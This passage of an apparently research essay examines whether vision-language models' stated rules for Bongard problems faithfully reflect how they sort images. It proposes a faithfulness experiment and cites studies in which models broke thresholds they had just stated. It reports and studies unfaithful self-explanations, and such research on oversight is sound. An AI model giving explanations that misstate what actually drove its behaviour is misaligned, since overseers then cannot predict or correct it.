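| What true rival rules could cover | Not measured | Up to 24 | 5 to 10 |

As before, the resemblance figures combine stated rules with classifier scores. For Bongard-OpenWorld, the upper limit assumes Claude could sort as well as SNAIL, the best trained learner on that dataset. The 24 points for rival rules come from GPT-4o, so they are only a rough guide to Claude. The last two rows can't be added, because a model might sort a problem by resemblance and also state a true rival rule for it.

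For everyday photographs, the choice of prompt accounts for about half the gap or a little less. Resemblance could explain more than half of the rest on Bongard-HOI. It explains much less on Bongard-OpenWorld, where even the upper limits for resemblance and rival rules together would only just account for the remaining 39 points. There, Claude may well have picked up the concept in a form it could use for sorting but didn't put into words. Misread photographs probably matter little by themselves, since the models sorted nearly every pair correctly, but they could make a strict model discard a rule it would otherwise have stated.

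There is less of a gap to explain for abstract figures. Better prompts close about a quarter of Claude's gap on the drawings. Resemblance could explain most or nearly all of the rest, and rival rules a few points. Perception matters more here than on photographs, but it mainly explains why both scores are low. On Bongard-RWR, after correction for guessing, the proprietary models sorted images no better than they stated rules, so there is no gap to explain.

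## What the gap means for self-explanation as transparency

A model that could report the rule it sorts by would be easier to oversee. People could read the rule, decide whether it was sensible and predict where the next image would go, without having to look inside the model. The gap between sorting and stating seems to show that models can't do this. On the everyday photographs of Bongard-OpenWorld, Claude 3.5 Sonnet placed both new images correctly in 96 problems out of 100, but even with its best prompt it stated only 53 of the designers' rules. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

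1. A model that places new images correctly is sorting by the designer's rule.
2. If the rule a model states reports what determined its sorting, then a model that sorts by the designer's rule will state the designer's rule.
3. In many problems, models place the new images correctly but state some other rule.

If all three are true, the rule that a model states in those problems does not report what determined its sorting.

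### Testing the premises

There is good evidence that models can sort images correctly while stating a rule other than the designer's, at least for everyday photographs. With its best prompt, Claude did this in at least 43 of the 100 Bongard-OpenWorld problems, though some of the rules the judges rejected were probably true alternatives to the designer's. The claim doesn't extend to Bongard-RWR, where photographs show abstract rules and the proprietary models had no gap between sorting the images and stating the rule.

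The same totals show that checking Claude's stated rule against the answer key would have helped little in deciding whether to trust its sorting. Claude failed to sort only 4 of the 100 problems. No matter which ones those were, it sorted at least 91% of the problems where the judges rejected its rule and at least 92% of those where they accepted it.

A model that sorts correctly may not be sorting by the designer's rule. Małkiński and colleagues tested each problem with two new images, and many other rules or cues would place both correctly. A model using one that agrees with the designer's rule on 90% of new images would get both right 81% of the time. A tester would need 29 images per problem to bring such a model's chance of a perfect score below 5%.

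GPT-4o's results give a concrete reason for doubt. In Vaishnav and Tammet's two-step design, it labelled 88% of Bongard-OpenWorld photographs correctly using only its own written rule and the new photograph. By the earlier formula for pairs, this corresponds to about 95% on pairs. GPT-4o scored 94% in the Warsaw study, where the judges accepted at most 52 of its 100 rules. The match may be partly luck, because the two studies used different samples and prompts. Still, GPT-4o could apparently have sorted nearly all the Warsaw pairs by following its own rules, even though the judges would have marked about half of those rules wrong. In that case, its rules would have been faithful explanations despite the gap of more than 40 points.

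The premise that links reporting to stating holds only if the model states the rule and sorts the images on the same basis, even though it looks true by definition. The Warsaw team tested stating and sorting in separate conversations. Claude's stating score varied greatly with the prompt, so what it noticed evidently did too. A rule stated in one conversation may therefore be a poor guide to how the model sorted images in another, even if it accurately reflects what the model had noticed at the time.

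The prompts also asked the model what separates the two groups of images, not how it had sorted any images. Its answer is a claim about the puzzle, so a wrong answer may just be a mistake about the puzzle. The results of Wüst and colleagues also cannot show whether models sort by the rules they state, because their models never had to sort by rules of their own.

### Correct rules and faithful rules

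A tester can check whether a stated rule is correct by comparing it with the designer's rule, but has to compare it with the model's own sorting to check whether it is faithful. A rule can pass both tests, only one, or neither.

| Stated rule | What determines the sorting | Correct | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| A birthday cake with candles | A program that checks for a birthday cake and candles | Yes | Yes |
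| Someone is holding something (designer's rule: "carrying surfboard") | A program that checks whether someone is holding something | No | Yes |
| Figures nested three deep (BP#71) | Small differences in perimeter | Yes | No |
| The arc opens away from the triangle (BP#75) | Something else that fits the drawings | No | No |

The cake and surfboard rules come from the Darmstadt group's programs, which are built to sort by the rule they state. The rule is therefore faithful, at least down to the model's list of what each photograph contains. The BP#71 case is partly hypothetical. The decision tree sorted those drawings by perimeter and stated no rule. A vision-language model could sort them the same way, recite Bongard's solution from memory, and get full marks for both sorting and stating the rule.

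The system built by Langenfeld and colleagues answered BP#75 with a rule that, taken literally, puts every drawing on the wrong side. The rule is unfaithful if the system classified the drawings by some other test, but faithful if the system tried to apply the rule and misread the drawings. The published answers don't show which happened.

For someone overseeing a model, a wrong rule that describes how the model actually sorts images can be more useful than a correct rule that it doesn't use. A person who reads that the surfboard program only checks whether someone is holding something can predict its mistakes, such as accepting a photograph of a man with an umbrella. But if a model states the rule "figures nested three deep" while actually measuring perimeters, a reader would be misled into expecting it to sort new drawings of any size correctly.

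When a model sorts correctly but states the wrong rule, the case could belong to either of the two rows with incorrect rules. The surfboard program places many photographs correctly because people who carry surfboards are usually holding them. The Warsaw scores don't distinguish a model that sorted by a rule like this from one whose stated rule had nothing to do with its sorting.

### An experiment that would measure faithfulness

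Vaishnav and Tammet came fairly close to measuring faithfulness when they had Pixtral 12B label photographs using GPT-4o's rules, but they compared Pixtral's labels with the answer key. They needed to compare them with GPT-4o's own labels from a test in which it was given all the examples.

In a full experiment, the model would see the twelve images of a problem, state the rule and sort new images one at a time, all in one conversation. People who have seen neither the twelve images nor the answer key would then use the stated rule to sort the same new images. They could also answer that the rule doesn't determine where an image goes, since readers can't predict the model's sorting from a rule too vague to apply. The tester would then count how often the model put an image on the same side as the people applying its rule.

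Most new images would help little with this, because a wrong rule that fits the twelve examples will often give the same answer as the designer's rule on other images. The set needs images on which the two rules give different answers. In the surfboard problem, a man holding an umbrella fits "someone is holding something" but not "carrying surfboard", and a woman with a surfboard strapped to her back fits only the designer's rule. The tester can't choose these images until the model has stated its rule. Photographs could come from a large labelled collection, and drawings could come from programs that draw new scenes from a rule, like those Xu and colleagues trained a model to write.

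Suppose a model states a wrong rule in 50 problems. For each problem, the tester finds ten new images on which the stated rule and the designer's rule agree and ten on which they disagree, for a total of 500 images of each kind. The table shows invented results for three imaginary models.

| Imaginary model | Rules agree: sorted as both require | Rules disagree: sorted by the stated rule | Rules disagree: sorted by the designer's rule |
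|---|---|---|---|
| A | 480 (96%) | 450 (90%) | 50 (10%) |
| B | 480 (96%) | 60 (12%) | 440 (88%) |
| C | 480 (96%) | 250 (50%) | 250 (50%) |

Model A sorts by the wrong rule it stated, so its explanations are incorrect but mostly faithful. Model B sorts by the designer's rule, or something very close to it, but states a different one. The conclusion of the argument from the gap fits only Model B. Model C might follow its stated rule in half the problems and the designer's rule in the other half, or it might sort by a resemblance that has little to do with either rule. Scores for individual problems would help distinguish these two possibilities, because following one rule or the other would produce scores near ten or zero out of ten, while following an unrelated cue would produce many scores in between.

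All three models look the same on images where the rules agree, and these make up most of an ordinary test set. If the rules disagreed on one new image in twenty, Model A would sort about 92% of images by the designer's rule and Model B about 96%. A test with a hundred problems could easily fail to detect that difference.

The experiment also needs a baseline, because people might predict the model's sorting just as well without its rule. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, took such a baseline from earlier work on text and added a correction for how much room the observers had to improve. They have observers predict a model's answers to related questions, first without its explanation and then with it. If the observers' accuracy is $a_0$ without the explanation and $a_1$ with it, the corrected gain is

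$$G = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}.$$

This has the same form as the correction for guessing, with the observers' unaided accuracy in place of the chance level. A gain of 1 means the observers made every prediction correctly with the explanation, and a negative gain means the explanation misled them.

For the imaginary models, suppose that observers who see only the twelve examples always find the designer's rule and use it to predict, and that observers who get the stated rule follow it exactly. For Model A, the stated rule raises observers' accuracy from 53% to 93%, a gain of 0.85. For Model C, accuracy stays at 73%, a gain of zero. For Model B, accuracy falls from 92% to 54%, a gain of −4.75, so people overseeing it would be much better off not reading its explanations.

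Some disagreement between a model's rule and its sorting would come from misread images, as may have happened in BP#75. To detect this, the tester could have the model apply its own rule to each new image in a fresh conversation, without the twelve examples. If the model first sorted an image differently from the human readers but now puts it where they did, it probably didn't misread the image. The tester should also repeat the sorting several times, because no rule can predict a model's placements if they often change from one run to the next.

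The order of the two tasks also matters. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* describes a prompt in which a model first explains its answer, then gives the answer in a follow-up turn with the explanation still visible.

If a model states the rule before sorting, it can read its explanation and follow it, so the written rule may help determine the sorting. *Counterfactual Tests* (2026) uses the same explanation-first order for questions about single images. If the model sorts first, it can only use the rule to report or try to justify what it has already done. Running both orders would show whether models keep to their rules only when they write them down beforehand.

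### Tests with images

*When to Call an Apple Red* (Nemitz, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2026) compared models' stated rules with their own behaviour on images, though not on Bongard problems. The researchers coloured in line drawings of familiar objects and plain shapes, filling between 0% and 100% of each one. A model had to state how much of an object must be red, for example, before it would call the object red, and also say what colour the object in the drawing was. Since the rule is a number, the researchers could apply it themselves. A model that sets its threshold at 50% but calls an apple red at 30% has broken its own rule.

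Nemitz and colleagues tested GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5-9B. All five models broke their own rules more often on objects with a usual colour than on plain shapes. In one response, GPT-5-mini set a threshold of 50%, described the apple as mostly white and answered "red". The paper reports that GPT-5-mini broke its rules in nearly 60% of cases on objects with strong colour associations. It also says that the model's faithfulness fell to about 40% at its lowest, so the 60% may describe the hardest levels of colouring rather than an average.

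Misjudging the amount of colour can't explain GPT-5-mini's behaviour. When the researchers asked directly what percentage of an object was coloured, GPT-5-mini and Claude Opus 4.6 both gave estimates close to the truth. The other three models tended to overestimate, which would lead them to name a colour too early even if they were trying to follow their thresholds. But overestimating alone wouldn't explain why they did worse on familiar objects. After the researchers allowed for the amount of line work in the drawings, the difference between objects and shapes ranged from 5 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 32 for Qwen3.5-9B.

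Models also stated higher thresholds when the drawing in view had more colour. Qwen3.5-9B's threshold for familiar objects rose from 30% for uncoloured drawings to over 60% for fully coloured ones, while GPT-5's barely changed. This supports the objection to using separate prompts for stating and sorting, because the rule a model states may depend on which image it is shown.

The study shows that a vision-language model can break a simple rule it has just stated, even when it can see what the rule requires. It doesn't show how often this happens in Bongard problems, where the model has to find the rule from examples. If the effect of familiar objects carried over to these problems, models would follow their stated rules better on Bongard's drawings than on photographs, although they state the designer's rule more often on photographs.

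*Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing for Faithfulness in Vision-Language Model Explanations* (Ding, Vasa and Ramadwar, 2025) tests explanations by editing the image. A model answers a question about a photograph and explains its answer. An image generator then alters the things the explanation mentions, and the researchers check whether the answer and explanation change accordingly. They report substantial gaps in faithfulness across 120 examples. In a Bongard problem, a tester could erase the candles from a birthday cake and see whether the model moves the photograph to the other side. This would test whether the candles mattered, but it wouldn't reveal causes the model left out of its explanation.

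### Evidence from text

Researchers have made this kind of comparison more often with text, where a program or another language model can easily apply a stated rule. Instruction Induction, a 2023 method that *Beyond Prediction* (2026) describes, has a language model write an instruction from examples and scores the instruction by how well it works on new inputs. In *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) found that GPT-4 stated about 72% of rules correctly for the three kinds of rule it was best at sorting by. A version of GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned to sort accurately did not state any of 200 rules correctly. In the text games of *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026), models that stated the rules better also tended to play more efficiently. The correlation was 0.54 for models and 0.85 for people.

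The most directly relevant result comes from *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025), in which GPT-4 wrote a rule and then labelled objects described in words. Its labels were about 93% correct by the end of each problem, but its final rule was equivalent to the true one for only 15 of 34 simple logical rules. Even so, 96.3% of its labels fitted its own rule. So a model can sort well and almost exactly in line with the rule it states, even when that rule is usually wrong. However, GPT-4 wrote the rule before labelling, so it had the chance to follow it.

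Newer models' explanations are informative but incomplete. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, most of them reasoning models. They found that explanations improved observers' predictions, with gains of 0.11 to 0.37, but that 5% to 15% of explanations led every observer to the wrong prediction.

### People who can't state their rules

People also classify things by rules they can't state. Arthur Reber (1967), in *Implicit Learning of Artificial Grammars*, had people memorise strings of letters that followed a hidden grammar. They could then judge whether new strings followed it with accuracy well above chance, but they couldn't say what the rules were. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described shoppers who chose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason,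 and nearly all denied that it could have mattered. Loo and colleagues mention a similar difficulty in the human experiment they based their own on. Participants generally described rules much less specific than the ones they seemed to be following.

A model can therefore have learned something real about a Bongard problem without being able to put it into words, and a wrong statement of the rule isn't by itself a sign of deception or of a defect found only in machines. This doesn't mean that models and people fail for the same reasons, or that a model's explanations deserve the trust we give to people's. The Bongard studies also don't show how large the gap is in people, because the Warsaw and Darmstadt teams had people state rules but not sort new images.

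Nemitz and colleagues compared people with models and concluded that people follow their stated rules while models don't. Before seeing the drawings, their 173 participants set an average threshold of 60% for calling an object coloured, but they began doing so at about 33%. The researchers attribute this to people's tendency to overestimate how much of a picture is coloured. The research they cite puts the overestimate at 10 to 20 points, which would make 33% look like 53% at most, so it may not explain the whole difference. When the researchers used thresholds fitted to what people did, faithfulness stayed above 80%. But that shows only that people were consistent, which they could be without having reported the right threshold.

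Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people often explain their choices using common beliefs about why anyone would choose that way, so an outsider could give much the same explanation. Mayne and colleagues tested this in models by replacing each model's explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. Observers gained 0.30 to 0.36 from the models' own explanations and 0.28 to 0.33 from the replacements. The models' own explanations were consistently better, which suggests some self-knowledge, but most of what observers learned from them could have come from another model. A Bongard experiment should include the same comparison, using rules from other models that sorted the images the same way.
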